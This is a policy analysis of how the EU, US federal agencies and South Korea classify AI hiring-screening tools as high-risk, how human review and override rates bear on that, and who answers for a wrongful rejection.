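The employer can improve the estimate with little extra work by adding the 6 overturned files to the blind pile. If the new judges would also have rejected 2 of those applicants, the reviewers caught only 4 mistakes, at most 16% of the total. A larger sample also helps. If 200 files contained 16 mistakes, the range would narrow to about 30 to 76, and the largest share of mistakes the reviewers could have caught would fall from 24% to 20%.

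If the judges found no mistakes in a sample of 100 files, that would be good news, but there could still be about 20 among the 600.

The override rate of 1% (6 out of 600) could not have shown any of this, because it depends on three quantities: the share of recommendations that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers overturn (*c*), and the share of correct ones they overturn by mistake (*f*).

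override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The employer sees only the result on the left. Very different reviewers can produce the same 1%, as the table shows.

| Wrong recommendations among the 600 | Wrong ones overturned | Correct ones overturned | Share of errors caught | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 25 | 6 | 0 | 24% | 1% |
| 48 | 6 | 0 | 13% | 1% |
| 90 | 6 | 0 | 7% | 1% |
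| 48 | 0 | 6 | 0% | 1% |

The first row shows excellent reviewers checking an excellent tool, while the last shows reviewers who do nothing useful and let in six unqualified applicants. The Polish clerks' override rate of just under 1% is ambiguous for the same reason, but separate evidence that they lacked time and feared their supervisors makes their review look nominal.

A high override rate would be no more informative. Green notes that some official guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A reviewer could satisfy that guidance by overturning every fifth recommendation without reading anything. If 48 of the 600 recommendations were wrong, she would overturn 120 but catch only about 10 of the errors, and she would let in about 110 people whom the tool had rightly rejected. The override rate becomes useful once the employer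 knows the tool's error rate, or if the override rate changes suddenly. If a reviewer overturned 5% of recommendations in March and none in April, the employer has reason to ask why.

Reviewers who read every CV could still do poorly in the blind test by making the same mistakes as the tool. That is hard to believe when they spent one minute on each file and, according to the log, never opened some of the CVs. But if they did read everything and still missed three-quarters of the errors, a federal agency might have a case that its use of the tool is not high-impact, because the US test depends on whether the review is independent, not on whether it works.

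Blind re-judging also misses the kind of bias that Wilson and colleagues found, in which the tool chooses between equally good candidates. Rejecting either candidate isn't a clear mistake, so no judge will mark the rejection as wrong. To detect this bias, the employer has to compare selection rates for whole groups. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants are women and 500 are men, and the tool lets through 160 women and 240 men. The selection rates are 32% for women and 48% for men, an impact ratio of 0.67, which is below the warning level of 0.8. Even if all six applicants whom the reviewers rescued were women, the ratio would rise only to 0.69.

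## Recording, publishing and correcting a determination

An employer can find out how many mistakes its reviewers miss by having a sample of applications judged again. The result may change the tool's classification, depending on what the employer claimed about its reviewers when it classified the tool, so there must be a written record of that claim. US agencies have to publish part of their reasoning. EU providers keep their reasoning for the authorities and register a short entry, and South Korean companies can ask a ministry to check theirs.

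### Three ways around the minimum practices

Under Vought's memorandum, a US federal agency can use the screening tool without following all seven minimum practices if it determines that the use is not high-impact, waives particular practices or runs the tool as a pilot.

| | Not high-impact | Waiver | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision | The Chief AI Officer, who certifies the pilot |
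| What the agency may skip | All seven practices | The practices named in the waiver | All seven, except where following them is practicable |
| Report to OMB | On request | Within 30 days | None specified |
| Renewal | None | Every year | None, but the pilot must be small and short |

A determination that a system is not high-impact takes the least effort and removes the most duties. If an agency has nobody free to review its impact assessment independently, a waiver would excuse it from that one practice, and the Chief AI Officer would have to certify every year that the waiver was still valid. If an official instead writes that staff independently review every application, the agency can drop all seven practices.

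This may be why waivers are rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a waiver for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Department of Energy waived the independent review but also listed the tool as not high-impact. If that classification is right, the department did not need a waiver.

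Vought requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and waiver with its justification, or to state that they have none. They must also publish an AI use case inventory, an annual list of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the fields of that inventory, which include a multiple-choice question about whether a use is high-impact but no field for the reason. Agencies must answer questions about testing, appeals and other safeguards only for deployed high-impact uses, so an official who changes a classification to "not high-impact" has much less to fill in.

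### The 2025 inventory in numbers

The consolidated inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses. Agencies classified 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies put another 110 in a new category for uses they presumed were high-impact but determined were not.

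Published accounts differ on other totals. Brookings counts 41 agencies and 69% growth in uses since 2024, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56 agencies and 105% growth. The growth rates differ because Government Executive starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, and Brookings' percentage implies a starting point of about 2,140.

Two departments made more than half of the 110 determinations. The table's agency totals come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent recount of OMB's file. The Homeland Security figure comes from Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, and the Health and Human Services (HHS) figure comes from FedScoop.

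| Department | All uses | High-impact | Presumed, but determined not | Determined not, as a share of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security (DHS) | 238 | 55 | 49 | 47% |
| HHS | 447 | 2 | 13 | 87% |
| All others | 2,926 | 388 | 48 | 11% |
| **Total** | **3,611** | **445** | **110** | **20%** |

The presumed list is especially broad for policing and border control, so it probably includes more uses that fall short of the definition, which partly excuses DHS. But the Justice Department also does a lot of police work, and it kept 114 uses as high-impact. Even if all 48 determinations in the "others" row were its own, its share would be 30%. The difference is a good reason to check DHS's 49 determinations before those of other departments, though it does not show which of them are wrong.

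### Reasons that rest on a human reviewer

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. If the agencies themselves wrote "the", they applied a narrower test than Vought's "a principal basis".

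DHS justified most of its determinations by saying that the AI only supports its staff, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It had used a similar argument under the previous rules. Just Security, a law and policy website, criticised the department for deciding that some uses did not affect rights because a person reviewed the output, even though that output could still contribute to an investigation or prosecution.

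DHS does not always reason this way. Customs and Border Protection uses a tool that searches social media for information about travellers. In the tool's inventory entry, *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, DHS writes that officers manually review the results and that the output is not the "sole basis" for any decision, but it still classifies the tool as high-impact. This correctly applies Vought's test, which does not require the output to be the only basis.

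### Addresses for immigration officers

ELITE is software from the data company Palantir that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to find people it may deport. Its AI extracts addresses from records such as warrants. DHS writes that the outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions. It also writes that officers review the leads to decide which are actionable. DHS therefore put ELITE in the "determined not" category.

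According to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, officers can also fill a map with potential targets, open a dossier on each person and see a "confidence score" for the person's address. 404 Media reports that ICE uses ELITE to decide which neighbourhoods to raid, and Tech Policy Press criticises the classification for that reason.

The department's best defence is that Vought's rules apply to the AI function and not to the whole system. If the AI only copies addresses out of documents, the map and the dossiers could be ordinary software. But the address determines where officers go, and a wrong one could send them to a stranger's home. The main question is whether an officer checks the address against the original warrant before anyone acts on it. "Determine which are actionable" could include that check, or it could mean only deciding which leads are worth a visit. DHS could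 settle much of the dispute by explaining what the review involves.

### Reports about children in danger

The Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of HHS, receives hundreds of "notice of concern" forms a day about the safety of children it has released from its care, and has a backlog. In 2024, HHS's *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions* described an AI system that would recommend which forms staff should review first "but not make decisions". HHS classified the system as safety-impacting.

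The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry under a new title, "Structuring Notice of Concern Data". HHS now says the AI extracts facts from the forms and checks whether they are complete. HHS determined that the use is not high-impact because it is "narrowly focused" on these tasks. FedScoop reports that the new entry does not mention prioritisation.

The new classification is defensible if HHS removed the ranking. If it only removed the word, the AI could still rank a report about a child in danger last without any staff member deciding that it should wait. Outsiders can't even be sure the two entries describe the same system, because OMB lets agencies delete identification numbers from their public inventories.

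Another HHS entry, closer to the screening tool, is a plan to have generative AI read essays from applicants for nursing and health service scholarships and do "the first cut at scoring". HHS flagged this use in 2024, but in 2025 did not even list it as presumed high-impact. The written notice to the Chief AI Officer is required only for uses on the presumed list, so an agency that decides a use was never on the list can skip the notice. Scholarship scoring arguably belongs under the presumed category for federal benefits, and it could also meet the definition of high-impact directly because it affects access to education.

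### What stays out of the public list

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not submit inventories to OMB, so a Defense tool for screening civilian applicants would not appear in the inventory, even where Vought's rules apply to it. The department must still publish its waivers, because OMB exempts only the intelligence agencies from this. Agencies that submit inventories leave out AI that is part of a national security system and most AI they use for research.

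Agencies may withhold other entries if publishing them would conflict with the law. OMB says agencies may not withhold an entry just to hide a violation or avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics counts 24 withheld entries, 15 of them at NASA. The Justice Department also withholds some information because of legal restrictions on sharing it, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Brookings notes that the inventories do not account for AI that the Department of Government Efficiency deployed.

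An agency may also fail to report a high-impact use because it looks routine. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including writing first drafts and summarising long reports, but they must report any high-impact use separately. They can do so only if someone recognises it. A human resources employee who pastes 200 applications into the office chatbot and asks for summaries may consider this ordinary office work, and the agency may never list it.

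Inventories were also unreliable before the current rules. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that only five of the 20 agencies it examined had given comprehensive information about every AI use. Agencies still report the data themselves.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

After the 3 April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Labor reported one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents, and said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short of the standards. Homeland Security, Justice, HHS, Commerce and Transportation had not published updates.

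Some agencies changed the classification instead. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records management system was not high-impact, and the Department of Energy decided the same about two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The timing looks suspicious, but at least the Copilot change may be correct, because an assistant that mostly drafts emails and finds documents should never have been classified as high-impact.

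The consolidated inventory makes non-compliance look more widespread than it is. AI Analytics found that agencies had left each safeguard field blank for about seven in ten of the 445 high-impact uses, and that only 16 had an established appeal process. But many of those uses are still in development, and OMB requires the safeguard answers only for deployed ones. Brookings provides a better measure, finding that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information, though even that figure is probably out of date. In the consolidated file, agencies report completed testing for only 45 uses, while Veterans Affairs alone now says it has met the requirements for twice that many, so the file apparently does not include that department's update.

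DHS published its revision in July, three months late. FedScoop reports that the Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact, the only change in that direction. Customs and Border Protection downgraded its identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard answers it had already filled in. The deletion may not have broken any reporting rule, because OMB asks for those answers only for high-impact uses, but it removed evidence that would have helped outsiders judge the change. ICE moved a licence plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the minimum practices, and removed its safeguard information.

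ICE used a résumé-screening tool that scored applicants with OpenAI's GPT-4 while it was still testing the tool and writing the impact assessment. ICE has since retired the tool. A retired use has to appear in only one more public inventory, so applicants who later want to know whether software scored them may find no record of it.

The Chief AI Officer can reverse a wrong determination, but Vought's memorandum sets no fine and gives the people affected no rights.

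### Registration and reclassification in the EU

An EU provider that relies on the filter must finish its written assessment before it sells the system, and must show it to national authorities if they ask. As adopted in 2024, the Act required the provider's entry in the EU database to name the filter condition and briefly explain why it applied. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration to save companies work, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in the July 2026 amendments.

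The database is public, except for a closed section for police and border authorities. A job applicant could look up the vendor of a CV parser but not the private employers that use it, because among deployers only public authorities have to register.

The duty to document and register applies only to a provider that accepts that its system is on the list and claims the exemption. A vendor that calls its screening tool a "talent insights platform" and decides that it isn't for recruitment at all has no assessment to file, so, as with the scholarship scoring at HHS, the stronger claim requires less documentation.

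Article 80 of the AI Act sets out what happens when a market surveillance authority has good reason to think that a provider has wrongly used the filter:

1. The authority evaluates the system against the filter conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance and can set a deadline.
3. The provider must correct every copy it has made available in the EU, not only those in the country where the authority acted.
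4. If the provider misses the deadline, the authority can fine it and restrict the system or take it off the market.

A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements can be fined even if it then complies. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized companies). A provider that made an honest mistake therefore only has to do the work it should have done earlier, unless it fails to fix the problem in time. Authorities will have to prove intent to fine a provider straight away, which gives providers a reason to keep their assessments vague. None of this can affect a listed system before December 2027.

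### Asking the ministry in South Korea

A South Korean company that has assessed its AI may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the classification. The ministry can consult a committee of experts. EU providers and US agencies have no equivalent right to an official answer in advance.

The procedure is useful for a company that does not know whether its system is high-impact. A company that expects its system to be classified as high-impact has little reason to ask, because that answer would make it hard to claim later that it had misunderstood the rules. The AI Basic Act gives the right to ask to companies, so a rejected job applicant can't use it to find out whether an employer's tool is high-impact.

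The Act does not impose a fine for a wrong classification itself, but the ministry can order a company to correct a violation. A company that ignores the order risks a fine once the grace period is over.

### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose following the rules would cost the vendor of the screening tool €100,000. In South Korea, the vendor could misclassify the tool, ignore the ministry's order, pay the maximum fine of less than €20,000 and still save more than €80,000. In the EU, a small vendor with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000. Counting only fines, it would expect to save money by deliberately misclassifying the tool only if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was below about one in six. Fines are not the only cost in either place, because customers may leave, and the South Korean ministry can also order a company to stop.

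US agency officials face no fine, but their colleagues get impatient if the classification delays a project. The main pressure the other way comes from journalists and advocacy groups who read the inventories, so a missing reason or a deleted field matters more than it would in a system with inspectors.

### Errors that show in the record

A common mistake in US agencies is to classify a product instead of a use. Oak Ridge's entries are named after Copilot products, but the same assistant can tidy up an email or compare job applicants, and those uses need separate determinations. The sign of this mistake is an entry that has a brand name as its title and describes everything the software can do. An agency makes the same mistake if it adopts a European vendor's classification, which covers the product.

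An agency may also copy the vendor's statement that the software "only supports" recruiters, who make the final decision. The vendor cannot know whether this agency's officials open the files. You can usually recognize a copied reason because it would fit any customer and doesn't mention who reviews the output, how many cases they handle or which documents they read. The reasons DHS gave for ELITE and HHS gave for its tools have a similar weakness. Both departments largely repeated Vought's definition with a "not" in front of it, without giving facts to support that conclusion.

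Mistakes are hardest to spot when a determination was right at first and later became wrong. Suppose two officials split the 600 recommended rejections and spend 50 hours each, or ten minutes per file. In the next hiring round, the tool recommends 1,200 rejections and one of the officials has left. If the other still has only 50 hours, she can spend two and a half minutes on each file. The statement that an official reviews every application may still be true, but it no longer supports the classification.

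Vought's definition of a significant modification includes a change in the conditions of use that makes earlier documentation misleading, so this change should count. But nobody will notice it if the determination mentions only "independent review". If the official had written "two people, about 600 files, ten minutes each", anyone comparing this with the new round's figures could see that the agency has to make a new determination.

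## Who is accountable when human review does not change the classification

Suppose the employer has correctly recorded that the screening tool is high-risk even though a staff member approves the 600 rejections. The employer still needs her, because EU law, US federal policy and South Korean law all require human oversight of systems in this category. They differ on who has to arrange the oversight and who can complain if it fails. US agencies owe these duties to the government, and South Korean vendors owe them mainly to their customers, so the rejected applicant may have no one to hold accountable.

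### The EU: vendors design the oversight, employers staff it

The AI Act assigns oversight duties to the vendor in *Article 14* and to the employer in *Article 26*. Under Article 14, the vendor must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. The vendor can build a measure into the software, such as a button that reverses a rejection. It can also specify a measure for the employer to carry out, such as having the reviewer open the CV before she sees the recommendation.

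As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the vendor must enable the people who oversee the tool to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the tool
- stop it safely

The vendor only has to make these things possible, which is weak protection against automation bias because people can know about the bias and still follow the tool. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, adds that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more, and argues that Article 14 does not address this. If only 6 of the 600 recommendations were wrong, the reviewer would read about a hundred files for each mistake she could catch.

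Legislators were much more specific about remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although other laws can lift this rule for police and border authorities. The Act has no comparable rule for hiring.

The employer must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum per file and leaves the employer free to organise its staff. If the vendor's instructions limited reviewers to six files an hour, an employer that gave a reviewer sixty would be breaking Article 26. But customers buy the tool to save time, so vendors have a reason to leave the limit out. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that point to an organisational chart and assume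 it proves they have assigned oversight.

The employer must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. This applies even if the tool only assists with the decision. If the employer has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool until the problem is resolved and inform the vendor and the authorities.

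The Act places a further duty on public bodies, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Before first using the tool, a city council would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, describe the oversight and complaint arrangements, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. A private employer would not have to do this for a hiring tool, though lenders must for credit scoring.

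None of these duties binds vendors or users of hiring tools before December 2027.

### US agencies: duties to the government

A federal agency that uses the screening tool is responsible for both the system and the staff. Three of Vought's seven minimum practices concern people who work with the tool's output or are harmed by it. The agency must periodically train operators on the particular tool and how the agency uses it. It must provide oversight suitable for a high-impact use, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", which it can do by extending an existing appeals process.

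Oversight does not always require a person to approve each output. Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that cannot wait for human approval because it must act immediately to prevent harm. The agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

Before signing the impact assessment, the official must receive comments from the colleague who checked it independently. Signing puts the official on record above the reviewer, and Vought encourages agencies to choose someone who answers for the programme's results. If the colleague warned that the tool misreads job titles, the official can't later say that only the reviewer could have known.

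Yet the applicant can't enforce any of this, because Vought's memorandum gives the public no rights. Friedler and Selbst trace the minimum practices to a decade of advocacy that led to the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and then to M-24-10. The *Blueprint* was not binding. Agencies have to follow the practices that came out of it, but they answer to OMB rather than to the applicant.

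### South Korea: duties to the customer

Article 34 of the AI Basic Act requires companies that offer high-impact AI to manage its risks, prepare explanations, protect users, keep documents and have people supervise the system. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* also mentions a separate assessment of effects on human rights, which companies need only make an effort to carry out.

According to the Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on companies' duties, the decree that implements the Act requires a company to publish the main points of its plans, apart from trade secrets, on its premises or website. The company must also publish the name and contact details of the person who supervises the AI, and keep its evidence of compliance for five years. The supervisor can be an existing employee and doesn't have to watch the system around the clock. The ministry cares more about whether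 the supervisor has clear authority to step in and clear criteria for when to do so.

A company that builds a service on someone else's AI can rely on the developer's risk management, explanations and user protection if it does not significantly change the system. It can't rely on the developer's supervision in the same way, so the company closest to the use has to supervise the system itself.

The explanations and protection are for "users", who receive an AI product or service. The Act has a separate term, "affected persons", for people whose safety or basic rights the AI seriously affects. With the screening tool, the employer is the user and the applicant is the affected person. The vendor must therefore explain the tool to the employer, but the employer may have no duty to explain anything to the applicant.

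According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, the draft decree treats hospitals that use AI for diagnosis, banks that use it for loans and companies that use it in hiring as mere users. The law firm Shin & Kim similarly says that a YouTuber who makes videos with an AI service is a user and has no duties under the Act.

Rhim is more cautious in *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, warning multinational employers that the Act may cover them if they deploy AI that materially influences workplace decisions. According to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, companies that use off-the-shelf AI to provide a service do have duties. On that basis, a recruitment agency that screens applicants for clients would probably be covered, while an employer filling its own vacancies probably would not.

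Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, thinks the ministry caused the problem by using its rules to turn a law for affected persons into one for users. Developers now have to protect sophisticated customers who often have more control over how the AI operates. The result also fits badly with the Act's first article, which includes protecting human rights and dignity in the Act's purpose (CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). Park reports that a presidential council has called for amendments to correct the structure.

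### One wrongful rejection

Suppose a job requires three years' accounting experience. An applicant has exactly three, but two were as a "finance assistant", so an AI screening tool does not count them and recommends rejecting her. The reviewer approves the rejection after a minute without opening her CV. The table shows the consequences if the tool is classified as high-risk or high-impact. The EU column shows the rules that will apply from December 2027.

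| | EU | US federal agency | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must tell her that AI was used? | The employer | Nobody, under Vought's rules | Nobody, if the employer is a "user" |
| Who must explain? | The employer, if she asks | The agency, only as part of a review or appeal | The vendor, to the employer |
| Whom can an authority fine? | The vendor and the employer | Nobody | The vendor |
| Can she appeal? | Not under the AI Act, but perhaps under the GDPR | Yes, "when appropriate" | Not under the AI Basic Act |
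| Can she sue? | Under data protection or discrimination law | Under discrimination, privacy or other existing law | Under data protection or other existing law |
| What does the reviewer answer for? | Her work, to her employer | Her work, to her agency | Her work, to her employer |

In the EU, the applicant's main new right comes from Article 86. If an employer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system and the decision significantly harms her, she can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A reviewer's approval does not remove this right, because the article does not require the decision to rest solely on the AI. But an employer whose recruiter had read every CV could still argue that it based its decision on the CVs, not on the AI's output.

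AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an opinion that questions how much Article 86 of the AI Act adds if the GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation. The CJEU has since confirmed that right for automated decisions. Article 86 therefore matters most when a person was involved enough in the decision that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply.

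The explanation may show the applicant that the tool counted only one year, and she can write back with proof of the other two, but the AI Act does not make the employer reopen her case. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The GDPR may help the applicant do that. Because the reviewer never opened her CV, the rejection may count as solely automated, which would normally give her the right to contest it and have a person review it. She would probably not have that right if the reviewer had read the CV and made the same mistake.

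She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, which can fine the vendor for a badly designed tool or the employer for poor oversight, but a fine would not get her the job. The AI Act does not entitle her to compensation, so to be compensated she would have to show a breach of the GDPR and the damage it caused, or prove discrimination. Overlooking the title "finance assistant" is not discrimination in itself, though it could be if the mistake mostly affected women.

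Legislators did not postpone Article 86, and according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027. An applicant who invoked the article before then would have a weak case.

In the US, the applicant has a better chance of getting the mistake corrected than of getting anyone punished for it. If the agency offers a human review, an official who opens the CV will see the missing two years. But Vought's rules don't require anyone to tell the applicant that software recommended the rejection, so she may not know to look for this kind of mistake.

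In South Korea, she would have to rely on Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which lets people refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, or ask for an explanation. The employer would answer that a person signed off, so the decision was not fully automated. The vendor is unlikely to pay much either. *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?*, a page by the compliance company FairNow, lists three grounds for a fine: failing to appoint a local agent, breaking transparency rules and not complying with regulators. Poor supervision is not one of them, so the ministry would have to order the vendor to improve before it could fine it.

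### When the use is not high-impact

Now suppose the agency decides that the tool is not high-impact, because officials review every application independently. The minimum practices fall away, but Kupor tells agencies that the determination "changes nothing else". Before deploying the tool and periodically afterwards, they must verify that:

1. the AI-assisted steps correctly apply veterans' preference, the advantage that federal law gives many former soldiers in hiring
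2. those steps are accessible to people with disabilities, who can get reasonable accommodation
3. staff process applicants' data only in authorised tools with privacy protections
4. every hiring action remains documented and auditable
5. people found ineligible can still ask for reconsideration

The requirement to base selection criteria on a job analysis also still applies. The last item is the important one for the applicant whose experience was overlooked. It covers only findings that an applicant is ineligible, so it would not help someone whom the tool ranked 40th instead of 10th.

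Kupor says in a footnote that the item creates no new right. It only requires that the AI not interfere with existing procedures, such as the one for veterans whose preference an agency ignored. The memo as a whole creates no enforceable rights either. An agency that forgot to check its tool for veterans' preference would be failing to follow OPM's instructions, but a veteran would have to rely on the veterans' law itself.

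So the applicant has similar remedies whether or not the use is high-impact. But if it is not, the agency can skip the testing and monitoring that might have revealed the misread job titles before she applied.

In the EU, if a CV parser that qualifies for the filter drops two years of an applicant's history, the high-risk rules don't require anyone to tell her that software was involved, and Article 86 gives her no right to an explanation. The legislators' provision in Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act makes clear that the GDPR still applies, so she can ask what data the employer holds on her and have it corrected. A South Korean applicant also has to rely on data protection law if the vendor's tool is not high-impact, but she loses less because the AI Basic Act would have given her little anyway.

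### The nearest person takes the blame

When something goes wrong, it is easy to blame the person who signed off. Elish (2016) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human nearest to a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for its failure, which protects the system, even though she had little control over what it did.

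Memex's *This morning's Observer column* applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its software was driving. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was in control. The braking system might have made the crash less deadly.

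The reviewer of the 600 rejections is in a similar position. Her employer can truthfully say that a trained person with full authority to overrule the tool approved the decision, without mentioning that it gave her a minute per file. The vendor can add that its software only makes recommendations.

The reviewer is most exposed when an agency uses her review to avoid classifying a tool as high-impact. To do this, the agency has to say that her independent judgement justified each rejection, and Kupor wants her conclusion in the file. If the applicant with three years' experience then complains, either the reviewer read the CV and got it wrong, or she did not read it and the agency's determination was false. In both cases, her name is on the first document anyone opens. Because the agency no longer needs an impact assessment, a superior may never have signed to accept the risk.

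Giving human review no weight in the classification protects the reviewer better, because the vendor and the employer keep their own duties whatever she signs. If the vendor knew that the tool misread job titles and did not say so, that is the vendor's failure. If the employer did not train her and gave her one day to review 600 files, she can point to Article 26.

The protection is incomplete, however, because Article 26 gives her no right to refuse an impossible workload and does not stop her employer from disciplining her. An employer could even use her training certificate against her, since it shows that she knew about automation bias. South Korea's rule also leaves the supervisor exposed. It puts her name on the website so that people have someone to contact, while the managers who decide how much time she gets may stay anonymous.

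Reviewers should still be accountable when they had time to check the files and didn't, like a recruiter who had ten minutes for each file but signed off without opening any. A fair investigation would need the tool's logs to see which files she opened and staffing records to see how much time she had. EU law requires employers to keep the tool's logs but has no specific rule on records of reviewers' workloads, so an employer that wants to blame the reviewer has little reason to keep workload records.

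### Paying for good review

One objection to these rules is that they give employers no reason to pay for more than the minimum oversight. Reading the 600 files carefully takes 90 hours longer than a nominal review. If the tool is high-risk with either kind of review, a manager may prefer to skip the extra work and buy a short training course, which is easier to show an inspector.

An exemption would solve this only if someone checked the review. Otherwise, an employer that spends 10 hours on review could claim the exemption as easily as one that spends 100, and the careful employer would pay more for the same result. The replies from employers in New York suggest that many would claim it.

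Good review also benefits employers in the EU already, because it can keep a rejection outside the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions. An employer whose review is only nominal risks breaking both that ban and the AI Act. Careful review also finds good applicants whom the tool would have rejected, though an employer with 1,000 applications for a few jobs may have enough good candidates without them.

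The objection is partly right, because employers can be punished under Article 26 for bad oversight but gain nothing under it from having reviewers who are much better than required. Authorities could reward better oversight without exempting anyone, for example by inspecting employers less often if they share the results of blind checks on their reviewers.

### Duties on tools that people supervise well

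A second objection is that heavy duties discourage organisations from using helpful tools. An agency that needs an impact assessment, an independent reviewer and pre-deployment testing before it can use a tool to sort applications for one vacancy may do without the tool.

Kupor answers part of this by reminding agencies that a high-impact label "is not a prohibition on adoption". Vought says risk management should be proportionate to the expected risk, and tells agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. An agency that fills accounting jobs all year would not need to start over for each vacancy.

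The cost depends heavily on who does the work. In the EU, the vendor does most of it. If compliance costs the vendor €100,000 and it has 100 customers, each pays about €1,000 more. The employer's own duties also cost money, but a private company does not have to write a fundamental rights assessment for a hiring tool. In the US, each agency pays much more of the cost itself, so the objection is stronger there. The US test does let an agency avoid the cost when an official's own judgement justifies the decision.

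Duplication also accounts for some of the cost. CCIA complains that companies would have to adapt identical transparency notices to each country's rules, and asks South Korea to recognise notices that already meet another country's requirements. If the notices are equivalent, this would cut costs without taking anything away from applicants.

A careful reviewer would be a weaker reason to drop the tests, since she can't tell from one CV that the tool makes the same mistake with every former "finance assistant". Kupor does not say how many tools agencies have given up because of the high-impact label, so it is hard to tell how much useful adoption the duties prevent.
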